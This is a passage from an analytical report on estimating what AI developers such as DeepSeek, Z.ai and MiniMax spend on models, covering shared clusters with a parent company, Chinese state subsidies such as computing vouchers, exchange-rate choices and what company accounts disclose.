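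Accountants usually value such a grant on the day the company makes it, so the same 1% would have cost far less on paper in 2024. The grant also uses no cash, but it reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company. Shares therefore belong in an estimate of what it takes to attract the staff, but not in an estimate of how long a developer's money will last. Bonuses use cash, but they can arrive a year after the work, and at a developer tied to a hedge fund they may also depend on trading profits.

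### People on another payroll

Liang said in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) that the hedge fund High-Flyer would lend DeepSeek some staff in the early stage because the new company was short of people. If High-Flyer kept paying them and did not bill DeepSeek, their wages appear only in High-Flyer's accounts, even though they are part of the cost of DeepSeek's first models. If High-Flyer did bill DeepSeek, both companies recorded the cost, and an analyst who adds their accounts together has to subtract it once to avoid double counting.

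Students and university staff raise a similar difficulty. If ten doctoral students each spend half their time on a company's model while their university pays them $40,000 a year, the company pays nothing and the university pays $200,000 for the time. That $200,000 belongs in the cost of the project but not in the developer's own spending. A company without the university's help would have to spend $1.65 million to hire engineers for the same work at $330,000 a year, provided that they worked no faster than the students.

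Leaving out salaries that a university would have paid anyway would make a model such as the Swiss Apertus look almost free of labour costs. Author lists help in estimating these costs because they often give each person's employer. But they don't show who paid for the person's time, and a student on an internship may be listed under either the company or the university.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

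When DeepSeek was founded in 2023, it had access to a large cluster that someone else had already paid for. According to 于, High-Flyer's AI business built a first cluster of 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan, and in 2021 the fund began a second, Firefly II, with about 10,000 A100s for 1 billion yuan. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Liang himself bought thousands of chips that year as a side project.

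Firefly II cost about 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,000) per GPU, including servers and networking. It was cheap because its engineers did not use Nvidia's standard design. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that their version halved the construction cost and reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 servers. An outsider who multiplied 10,000 GPUs by the per-GPU price of a standard cluster would have estimated about twice the true cost.

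Patel and colleagues say High-Flyer and DeepSeek share chips and staff, and use the chips for trading, research, training and inference. They do not give each company's share. Liang told 于 that a purely quantitative trading business would need only "a few cards". If so, nearly all of the cluster was for AI research, though some of that research was about financial markets rather than language models.

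Accounts of who paid for DeepSeek differ. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* calls it fully funded by High-Flyer. In June 2026 The Information wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth, but two months earlier its *Deepseek* coverage had described the company as owned by High-Flyer. These accounts may describe the same money. 陳's *創收近49億人民幣！梁文鋒旗下幻方量化2025收益率56.6% 奪百億級量化基金業績榜第二* reports that Liang holds 85% of High-Flyer, so most of the fund's profits are his.

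How High-Flyer's support reached DeepSeek still matters for estimating costs. DeepSeek's accounts contain the whole cost if Liang took profits out of High-Flyer and put them into DeepSeek, which then paid its own bills, but not if High-Flyer let DeepSeek use its chips for free. At least some of the support seems to have been direct use of High-Flyer's computing, since Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek seeks new capital*, relaying CNBC, reports that High-Flyer provided computing as well as capital.

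No charges between DeepSeek and High-Flyer are public. 凤凰网科技's totals for DeepSeek's infrastructure spending combine rents with purchases and do not name suppliers, so any rent paid to High-Flyer cannot be separated out.

DeepSeek's financial relationship with High-Flyer seems to be changing. 陳 cites an industry estimate that the fund earned more than $700 million (nearly 4.9 billion yuan) in fees in 2025. Before High-Flyer's own expenses, those fees would have covered DeepSeek's 1.2 billion yuan of infrastructure spending that year four times over. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan, more than twice the fund's estimated income for all of 2025. As outside investors' money replaces High-Flyer's, more of the cost should pass through DeepSeek's own accounts, which will make the cost of its later models easier to estimate than V3's.

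### Model teams inside large companies

Alphabet, the parent of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has many more uses for chips than trading and research. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the range is only 551,000 to 700,000. DeepMind's range is wider because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other AI products. Even if the price per H100-equivalent were known, the upper bound of a cost estimate based on DeepMind's range would be two and a half times the lower bound.

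The price is also uncertain, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell most of them at a public price. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost to produce. They found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, or about 2.9-fold excluding models trained on TPUs. Alphabet's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 put the development of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with corporate costs such as finance and legal staff. That line is narrower than the group's total research spending, but it doesn't show spending on Gemini separately.

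Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies that publish group totals for research and capital expenditure, but not the cost of their Qwen and Hunyuan models. Both also rent computing to customers and use AI throughout their own services. ByteDance is private and publishes no full accounts. For all three, group capital expenditure is an upper bound on the cost of the model team's new hardware, but it is too high to rule out much. Estimating the cost of a single training run from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens gives a much narrower range. The cost of the team's experiments remains unknown unless the parent company discloses how many chips the team gets.

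### Dividing the cost of a shared cluster

Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a year, of which $90 million is fixed and $10 million, mostly electricity, varies with use. That split is close to that of the typical data centre described earlier, where operating costs were $0.9 billion of an annual $8.5 billion. If the model team takes 40% of the hours, its share of the cost depends on the allocation rule.

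| Rule | Calculation | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 40% of the $10 million that varies | $4 million | To find what the parent would have saved by refusing the team access |
| Proportional share | 40% of the whole $100 million | $40 million | To divide past spending among all users |
| Stand-alone cost, if the team needs every chip at its peak | $90 million plus $4 million | $94 million | To find what a developer without a parent would need |

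Incremental cost is the right measure only if the parent would have owned the same cluster anyway and had no other use for the hours. If the team displaces work that the parent then has to do on rented chips, the incremental cost should include the rent. It should also include the price of hardware bought for the team. High-Flyer had committed to the A100s two years before DeepSeek began, so DeepSeek's use of them added little cost beyond power and upkeep. But American rules allowed the sale of H800s to China only until October 2023, so whoever bought them legally did so around the time DeepSeek was starting up, probably with its models in mind. The incremental cost should therefore include much of the H800s' purchase price.

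Proportional shares add up to the full bill. If the parent uses the other 60% of the hours, its share is $60 million and the total is $100 million. Charging both users only their incremental costs would leave $90 million unassigned. But a proportional split depends on whether idle hours count. If the cluster is idle a fifth of the time and the team uses 40% of all available hours, the team accounts for half of the hours used, so its share could be $40 million or $50 million, depending on whether it pays for part of the idle time.

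The stand-alone cost depends on how evenly the team uses its chips over the year. A team that trains on the entire cluster for a few months and runs small experiments for the rest of the year needs all the chips, which would cost nearly the whole $100 million. A team that spreads its work evenly could use a cluster 40% of the size, for about $40 million. Renting can also lower the figure, because a developer that needs thousands of chips for only two months doesn't have to pay for them for the other ten.

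V3's training run can be priced in the same three ways. Electricity at 15 cents per chip-hour comes to about $0.4 million. Spreading the cost of the chips over four years at 80% use puts the run's share at $4.1 million. Renting the chips for the same hours at $2 per chip-hour would cost $5.6 million, the figure DeepSeek published. DeepSeek therefore chose a price close to what an outsider would have paid rather than the much lower cost to a company that already had the chips.

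For Firefly II the gap between the rules is even wider. Liang told 于 that electricity and maintenance cost about 1% of the hardware's price each year, or 10 million yuan. His interviewer suggested that the cluster loses a fifth of its original value each year, which Liang thought too high. At that rate, the cluster costs 210 million yuan a year in total. If DeepSeek used 40% of the hours, its incremental cost would be at most 4 million yuan, its proportional share 84 million and its stand-alone cost up to 204 million. Analysts who estimate DeepSeek's early spending without stating their rule could therefore be off by a factor of 50, even with a perfect count of the chips.

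The incremental and stand-alone costs can also be used to test for subsidy, as regulators have long done with telephone and electricity companies. In the example with the $100 million cluster, a charge of $15 million would more than cover the $4 million that the team adds to the parent's bills, but it would be far below the $94 million that the team might have to spend alone. Both sides would gain, and whether this counts as support from the parent depends on which of the two figures the charge is compared with.

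### Dealings between related companies

Accounting standards require a company to disclose its main transactions with its owners and with other companies under the same control. For a shared cluster, the useful entries are rent for computing, transfers of servers, loans, and fees for borrowed staff. If DeepSeek's accounts showed that it paid High-Flyer $20 million for 20 million GPU-hours, the price would be $1 an hour, below the $1.47 an hour that an H100 costs its owner over four years. That would suggest either a subsidy or older chips. The total hours would also set an upper limit on the computing DeepSeek could have done on High-Flyer's chips.

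DeepSeek has not had to publish such accounts, and even its investors get little information, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. The business registry is no substitute, because the registered capital it lists shows how ownership is divided and almost nothing about spending. DeepSeek's registered capital is just under 20 million yuan, even after a funding round that, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, raised $15 billion. The registry is more useful for tracing control. 杨 found that 31 new investors hold their stakes through a partnership, and that Liang owns 99% of the company that manages it.

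Outsiders would learn much more from a stock-market listing. Mint reports that DeepSeek is aiming to list in Shanghai early in 2027 and hired a chief financial officer in September. A Shanghai prospectus normally describes dealings with related companies and covers three financial years, so DeepSeek's should include 2024, when it trained V3. The listing may be delayed, however. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* relays a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator has informally told investment banks about pausing new listings.

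A developer that uses another organisation's chips for free may receive no invoice, so its related-party note may mention shared facilities without giving an amount. Group accounts cancel out payments between the group's own companies, so Alphabet's accounts do not show what DeepMind pays Google for computing. A subsidiary's own accounts can fill part of this gap. Those of DeepMind's main British company record its staff costs and what other Alphabet companies pay it for research, but they leave out the people and chips that Google pays for elsewhere.

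A developer's accounts might not show that a minor shareholder sold it computing at a discount. Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom all sell cloud computing, and 杨 lists them among the investors in DeepSeek's second round. Shanghai's rules generally treat a shareholder as a related party only if it holds at least 5%, and the two telecom companies' stakes from that round are well below that threshold. If either rented servers to DeepSeek at a discount, the accounts would probably record the lower price as an ordinary expense.

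## Measuring state support

A state, like a parent company, can lower a developer's bills by lending it chips, paying some of its staff or selling it services cheaply. The developer's accounts then show only part of what its models cost. To find the rest, an analyst has to separate what the developer pays, what the same resources would cost at market prices, and what the state gives up by providing them.

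Suppose a city owns a cluster and sells a developer 10 million chip-hours at $0.50 each, when the market rent is $2. The developer pays $5 million for computing that would cost $20 million on the market. Whether the city loses money depends on demand from other customers. If other customers would have taken every hour at $2, the city loses $15 million in rent. If the chips would have stood idle, the city gains $3.5 million after spending about $1.5 million on electricity.

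The $5 million is the developer's own cost, and it shows how much the company can do with its money. The $20 million is better for comparing the developer's efficiency with an unsupported rival's. The $15 million difference can overstate the developer's gain, because at $2 an hour the developer might have bought only 4 million hours and done without the rest.

### Computing vouchers

Many Chinese cities and provinces issue vouchers that pay part of a developer's bill at a commercial computing supplier. The table lists the terms of some of these vouchers in 2026, with dollar values converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

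| Place and user | Share of the bill | Most that one user can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, new-style research institutes | up to 50% | 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) |
| Beijing, companies with approved projects and contracts of at least 20 million yuan | up to 20% | 5 million yuan ($0.7 million) |
| Beijing E-Town, a development zone | up to 30% | 20 million yuan a year ($2.9 million) |
| Shenzhen | up to 50%, or 60% for start-ups | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |
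| Jiangsu province | up to 50% | 5 million yuan ($0.7 million) |
| Heilongjiang province | up to 50% | 4 million yuan a year ($0.6 million) |

Beijing's terms come from *算力券政策申报说明*, by the city's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经信局), and E-Town's come from *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (北京经济技术开发区, 2026). Shenzhen's are in a guide from its science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2026). *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026) reports the Jiangsu scheme, and the market data company SMM (2026) reports Heilongjiang's.

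For a large developer, the caps matter more than the percentages. At DeepSeek's assumed rent, V3's training run cost about 40 million yuan, so a Shenzhen voucher would have paid for a quarter of it instead of half. The cap would be much more restrictive for a company's whole research programme. In the first half of 2025, computing made up about 58% of Z.ai's total spending of $312 million. Without the cap, a voucher for half of that computing would have cut the company's spending by about 29%, or $90 million.

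That saving is only illustrative, and nothing in the table comes close to it. Half of Z.ai's computing bill was about 650 million yuan, more than Shanghai's whole budget for computing vouchers, which was 600 million according to 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). Under E-Town's cap, Z.ai would have saved less than 1%. Very small companies can save a much larger share. Shanghai normally pays up to 30% of computing rent, but the city and its districts together can pay all of it for up to a year, with priority for young and small firms.

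The rules also exclude some developers. Beijing pays only for computing from an unrelated supplier, which it defines as one with no direct or indirect shareholding, shared directors or revenue-sharing agreement linking it to the developer. DeepSeek could not claim a Beijing voucher for chips rented from High-Flyer, and apparently could not claim one for chips rented from a shareholder such as Tencent.

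Two developers with the same computing bill and the same subsidy can report different computing costs if their cities pay the subsidy differently. In Shenzhen, the developer deducts a voucher from its bill and the supplier redeems it, so the developer may record only the reduced amount as a cost. Beijing reimburses the developer afterwards, so the developer usually records the full bill as a cost and the subsidy as other income.

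Officials who run these schemes know far more than outsiders. The application forms in 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) require each job's chip model, number of chips, parameter count, training tokens, and start and end times to the second. Applicants must also provide an audit of what they paid each supplier. An official could use these records to calculate the utilisation and price that outsiders have to assume.

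### Electricity

The press gives discounted power more attention than its effect on costs deserves. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* relays a Financial Times report that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the beneficiaries. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) adds that the discount is for data centres using domestic chips.

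Cottier and colleagues' breakdown puts energy at 2% to 6% of development cost, so halving its price saves only 1% to 3%. The advantage may be smaller still, because Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity*. If they do that much less work per unit of electricity, they need 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same job. At half price, the data centre then pays 71% to 100% of what it would pay to run H20s at full price. The discount therefore mostly compensates companies for using Chinese chips, and a developer that rents its computing benefits only if the data centre passes the saving on.

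### Public clusters and the Shenzhen project

A public cluster can provide far more support than a voucher. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of 1,000 chips is worth $17.5 million, about 12 times Shenzhen's largest voucher. Digital Today reports that Shenzhen has also opened a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C chips, after an earlier phase was fully booked. When a cluster is full, the city can't sell the hours it gives to a favoured project, so it gives up close to the market rent.

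It can be hard to tell which company such a project supports. One example is the project mentioned earlier, which post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend chips. The Shenzhen government announced it, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). The technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team adapted V4-Pro and V4-Flash to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The team also rewrote much of the software that runs the models on Huawei's chips, nearly tripling utilisation to 34%.

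The training itself was small. The last stage for V4-Flash ran for 220 steps, each with 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 231 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on 32 trillion. Most of the expense was probably engineers' time and chip time for testing. If 1,000 chips ran for a month, the computing would be worth about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

None of the institute's spending belongs in the cost of V4, which DeepSeek had already made. The project looks more like support for Huawei, since better software makes its chips easier to sell. DeepSeek may benefit later if it trains V5 on Ascends and uses the institute's methods. That would lower DeepSeek's costs, but the institute's spending still would not count as DeepSeek's, as with distillation.

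### Grants and tax relief

Grants are the simplest form of support to measure, at least when a developer publishes accounts. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, both Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their yearly government grants when they listed in Hong Kong, and MiniMax had sought less government money than Z.ai. For an unlisted developer, outsiders may know only the limits of each programme. Shenzhen offers up to 30 million yuan per project in fields that include AI and requires recipients to contribute their own money, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划项目申请指南*. Jiangsu pays developers with registered models 30% of their research spending, up to 1 million yuan.

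A Shenzhen official said in February 2025 that the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan for AI policy that year, as reported in 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025). The money was for many companies and several kinds of subsidy. DeepSeek alone put more than twice that amount into infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026.

Tax relief has no comparable cap, but it helps only companies that have tax to pay. China lets companies deduct twice their qualifying research spending from taxable profit. For a certified high-technology company taxed at 15%, the extra deduction saves 15 yuan for every 100 yuan spent on qualifying research, which is worth far more than cheap electricity. Profitable groups such as Tencent and Alibaba benefit at once, while loss-making developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have to wait until they earn a profit and may never use the full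 deduction. The United States, Britain and France also give tax relief for research, so an analyst who adds it to the cost of a Chinese model has to do the same for American and European ones.

### State shareholdings and loans

The state fund that bought into DeepSeek in June 2026 was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* (2026). The size of its stake is not public. The Business Times reported that the round's largest outside shareholders were Tencent, which invested 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, which invested 5 billion. The state fund therefore probably invested no more than 5 billion yuan, which would buy about 1.1% of a company valued at 450 billion yuan after the round.

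Even if the fund invested the full 5 billion yuan, DeepSeek did not receive a gift of that size, because the fund got shares in return. The subsidy is the amount by which the fund overpaid:

subsidy in a share purchase = price paid − market value of the shares

If the fund paid 5 billion yuan for shares worth 4 billion, the subsidy was 1 billion. If it paid the same price as Tencent and CATL, the subsidy was probably close to zero. European state-aid law uses a similar test, based on whether a private investor would have accepted the same terms. The test is imperfect here because private investors may have valued DeepSeek more highly once they knew the state was backing it.

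Z.ai has relied on state investors for longer. ChinaTalk calls it a "state-fund darling" and connects this to its roots at Tsinghua University. In March 2025, Z.ai raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. Local funds often expect a company to open an office or hire people in their city, and the cost of meeting these conditions offsets part of any subsidy. State equity can also come from abroad. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $65 million into MiniMax's listing, but this is not evidence that the Emirates were subsidising Chinese AI.

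The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has measured subsidies in state equity for industries such as semiconductors by comparing companies' returns with what private investors would demand. This method works badly for young AI developers because many of them lose money. OpenAI's returns would also fall short, although private investors have invested tens of billions of dollars in it.

For loans, the calculation is easier:

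yearly subsidy in a loan = amount owed × (market interest rate − rate charged)

A developer that borrows 1 billion yuan at 2% when a commercial bank would charge 5% receives a subsidy of 30 million yuan a year. Counting the whole loan as a subsidy would overstate the support, as would counting the whole share purchase. The market rate is hard to choose because a commercial bank might refuse to lend to a loss-making start-up at any ordinary rate.

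### State purchases

When a government buys a developer's products, it adds to the developer's revenue without changing its costs. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, which in China are mostly state-owned, supplied 13.6% of Z.ai's revenue from models installed on customers' own machines, and other public-sector customers supplied 29.4%, according to ChinaTalk. These sales contain a subsidy only if the customers paid too much or bought something they would not otherwise have wanted. Even without a subsidy, a guaranteed order makes a developer's income safer and its borrowing cheaper.

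Some cities pay part of the price when private customers buy models. E-Town covers half of a contract, up to 5 million yuan, under 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). Shenzhen covers up to 30%, according to the city's industry bureau, 深圳市工业和信息化局. Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026) describes a national plan, issued by eight government departments in June 2026, to increase consumer demand for AI through subsidies, loans and investment funds. An analyst who subtracted such payments from the cost of training would confuse a developer's sales with its spending.

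### Abu Dhabi, India and Switzerland

The same accounting problem arises wherever a government pays for AI. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model with about 7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the computing cost about $10 million. The institute paid close to the market price with government money, so the state gave up about the same amount. The institute's accounts would show the full cost if it published them.

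India pays up to 40% of the computing bill for approved projects. Officials say the average price after the subsidy is about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. If every hour received the full 40%, suppliers charged about 108 rupees and the state paid 43. In that case, an analyst who used 65 rupees as the market price would understate the computing cost of an Indian model by two fifths.

The cost of the Swiss model Apertus is harder to estimate because it was trained on a public supercomputer. Its roughly 6 million GPU-hours would have cost $12 million at $2 each. At the H100 rates worked out earlier, the same hours come to about $9 million if the price of the machine is spread over four years, and $0.9 million for electricity alone. If the universities paid nothing for the time, their computing cost was zero. How much Switzerland gave up depends on how much other research was delayed.

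### Finding a reference price

Economists often measure a subsidy by its price gap:

subsidy = (reference price − price paid) × quantity

The International Energy Agency uses this method for fossil fuels, comparing what consumers pay with the world market price. For the city cluster at the start of this section, the gap is $1.50 an hour and the subsidy is $15 million. The method needs little information from the developer, but the estimate is only as accurate as the reference price.

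Export controls make that price hard to choose in China. If a shortage pushes the rent for a banned chip from $2 to $3 an hour, the gap in the example grows to $25 million, even though the city's support has not changed. A large public supplier could instead make the subsidy look too small. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials plan to join the country's computing resources into one grid and make processing power as easy to use as electric light. Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China will spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. If the grid sold most of China's computing at a low official price, that price would become the local market rate, and the measured subsidy would disappear.

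### What Soviet and Chinese military estimates got wrong

When there is no useful price, analysts can count the resources and cost each one separately. This is called building-block costing, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used it for the Soviet military, whose published budget was too small to be believable. The agency counted soldiers, tanks, ships and aircraft, then estimated what each would cost in dollars and in roubles. Analysts estimate a hidden AI budget the same way, by counting and costing chips, engineers and megawatts.

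In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. Its count of weapons had barely changed. Analysts had assumed that Soviet factories were more efficient than they were, so they had set the rouble prices of weapons too low. An estimate of AI spending can be wrong in the same way if the chip count is right but the assumed price or utilisation is wrong.

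The dollar figures had a different fault. The CIA priced Soviet conscripts at American military pay, so a pay rise in the United States made Soviet spending appear to grow. Multiplying DeepSeek's headcount by American salaries has the same weakness, because it estimates what a similar team would cost in California, which can be far from what DeepSeek pays. The CIA also took until 1983 to conclude that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since the mid-1970s, after years of assuming that they were still rising.

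Analysts estimate China's military spending by starting from the official budget, adding items they believe it omits and adjusting for lower local prices. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, arrived at $711 billion for 2022, about three times the official figure. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham, who study the Chinese military, have disputed the additions and price adjustments behind totals of that size. Their objections apply to AI budgets too, since analysts can easily add hidden items to a Chinese total and forget to add the same items to the American one.

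### Exchange rates and local prices

In 2026 a dollar bought about 6.8 yuan on the currency market. At purchasing power parity, the rate at which both currencies would buy the same basket of goods, it was worth about 3.5 yuan, because many things are cheaper in China. The choice of rate can nearly double a dollar estimate. The table shows a hypothetical developer that spends 1 billion yuan.

| Item | Yuan | At the market rate | At purchasing power parity |
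|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 600 million | $88 million | $171 million |
| Staff | 300 million | $44 million | $86 million |
| Electricity and buildings | 100 million | $15 million | $29 million |
| Total | 1 billion | $147 million | $286 million |

Neither total is right for comparing the developer's resources with those of an American company. The market exchange rate is correct for imports such as Nvidia chips, because low local prices in China don't make them cheaper. Local prices matter more for staff and buildings. Converting chips at the market rate and everything else at purchasing power parity gives $203 million. That is probably still too high, because the best AI researchers could work abroad and their pay is closer to American levels than most Chinese wages are.

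Estimates of industrial subsidies also depend on how currencies are converted. In *Red Ink* (2022), DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy put China's spending on industrial policy in 2019 at $248 billion at market exchange rates, or $407 billion at purchasing power parity.

According to Lenta.ru, Chinese data centres generally cost less than American ones because labour, parts and construction are cheaper and because of state subsidies. An analyst who treated the whole price gap as state support would wrongly include the savings on labour, parts and construction. Because of those savings, Epoch AI's $6.4 billion estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, which matches the typical cost per megawatt, may be too high even if the site received no subsidy.

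### Counting support only once

The developer's payment and the subsidy together make up the market price of the computing. In the city cluster example, an analyst can add the $15 million subsidy to the $5 million payment, or use the $20 million market price. Adding the subsidy to the $20 million would count it twice.

Adding up the maximum rates of overlapping programmes can give a subsidy that no developer could legally receive. A developer in Beijing might qualify for vouchers from both the city and its district, but national, city and district support together cannot exceed half of the approved computing cost. Shenzhen applies a similar limit when a project already has other public money for computing, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*.

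State investment creates larger errors. Suppose a state fund pays a fair price of 1 billion yuan for shares in a developer. The developer then spends 600 million of it renting computing from a state-owned cluster at the market rate. A newspaper could add the two amounts and report 1.6 billion yuan of state support, but the developer spent 600 million on computing and received no subsidy.

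## What company accounts show, and how earlier estimates compare

When a developer publishes accounts, outsiders no longer have to estimate its total spending from chips, salaries and subsidies, but they still have to work out what the total includes. Accounts cover a calendar year, while work on a single model can span two years and overlap with work on others. The timing of payments can also make a year look much cheaper or more expensive than it was.

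### What a listing document contains

A company that offers shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which normally includes about three years of audited accounts and describes any dealings with related companies, the company's risks and its main suppliers. American rules also require a company to name any customer that brings in more than 10% of its revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Neither Hong Kong nor the United States requires a developer to disclose the cost of each model, the number of chips it uses or the price it pays per GPU-hour.

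Developers can file a draft prospectus confidentially and publish it only when the sale approaches. Moonshot has done this in Hong Kong and is preparing to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, so outsiders cannot yet read its accounts. Published prospectuses can also have gaps. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus left third-quarter revenue and total purchase commitments blank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Companies usually fill in such figures before they set the share price.

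Epoch AI took the following figures from the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
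| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

The totals include shares given to staff, which use no cash, but leave out financing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities. Z.ai spent $30 million a month on research compute, almost twice MiniMax's $16 million.

MiniMax's $142 million for nine months is more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu used for a twelve-month period including those nine when they calculated the share spent on final training runs. MiniMax must have spent something in the other three months, so the twelve-month total is probably too low, and final runs probably took less than the 22.6% that Denain and Wu estimated.

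MiniMax and Z.ai both rent most of their computing. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. MiniMax's prospectus identifies its cloud suppliers only by letter. Five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore, and one is incorporated in both countries. Z.ai made some of its largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 from hardware sellers, but by 2025 all five of its biggest suppliers were cloud companies. Renting makes accounts easier to interpret, because a developer books the cost when it uses the chips. But without the suppliers' names, outsiders can't look up what chips those companies own or what they charge other customers.

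The two companies' later reports give new totals, but their published summaries have less detail on computing. MiniMax (2026) reported research and development expenses of $296.9 million for the first half of 2026, up from $124.3 million a year earlier. It attributed the rise mainly to cloud services for training but gave no amount. If MiniMax spent evenly over the first nine months of 2025, research compute made up about 76% of its research and development expenses. At the same share, research compute would have been about $225 million in the first half of 2026. If computing accounted for the whole increase, it would have been nearly $270 million.

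Z.ai's net loss for 2025 was 4.72 billion yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the company recorded 2.13 billion yuan in research and development expenses, a third more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Research compute made up about four fifths of these expenses in the first half of 2025. If that share has not changed, Z.ai spent roughly $250 million on research compute in the first half of 2026.

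Z.ai's spending on serving customers changed much more. Its cost of sales rose more than sevenfold to 702 million yuan (about $100 million), mainly because of computing fees, according to 李, in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. An analyst who assumed that inference still took 3% of Z.ai's spending would have missed most of this increase. Z.ai's planned second listing, in Shanghai, may provide more detail. The company aims to raise 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion for model development, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

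### Spending that the loss leaves out

Suppose a developer pays $100 million for computing in one year. It spends $20 million renting chips that it uses that year, $20 million on rent for the following year, and $60 million on servers that arrive in July and should last five years.

| Payment | Cash paid in year 1 | Cost booked in year 1 | Cost booked in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for year 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
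| Rent for year 2, paid in advance | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Servers | $60 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Total | $100 million | $26 million | $32 million |

If the developer uses all the chips for research, its research expense for the first year includes only $26 million of the $100 million. The advance rent stays on the balance sheet as a prepayment, and the servers as equipment worth $54 million. The cash flow statement shows the full amount, with the rent under operating payments and the servers under investing payments. In the second year the developer could pay for no new computing and still book an expense of $32 million. The booked cost is therefore a better measure of how much computing a developer used in a year, though the cash paid better reflects how fast it is expanding.

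DeepSeek's reported finances show the same effect on a larger scale. The figures come from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, which cited two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. Articles that repeat them add no evidence, and 凤凰网科技 notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed them. Repetition has also introduced an error. A summary box above 黄's article dates the 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending to the first seven months of 2025. The body gives 2026, which must be right, because the reported total for all of 2025 was only 1.2 billion yuan.

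Against that 11 billion yuan, DeepSeek booked costs of only about 1.2 billion and a loss of 715 million. 张 also reports in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that the company kept 44.6% of its 475 million yuan of revenue after the cost of providing its services, so that cost was about 263 million yuan. The rest of the booked costs, roughly 930 million yuan ($136 million), covered research, staff and everything else. Z.ai booked more than twice as much for research and development alone in six months, but DeepSeek's cash spending on infrastructure was almost four times what Z.ai booked for research and serving customers combined.

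The loss also hints at when DeepSeek got its hardware. If it had bought 10 billion yuan of servers on 1 January and spread the price over five years, it would have booked about 1.17 billion yuan by the end of July. That is nearly all of its booked costs, which would leave almost nothing for 300 employees or rented chips. So either most of the servers arrived late in the period, or much of the money was rent and deposits paid in advance. Late purchases are plausible because DeepSeek received its first outside investment only in June. From then on, 10 billion yuan of servers would add about 2 billion yuan a year to its costs.

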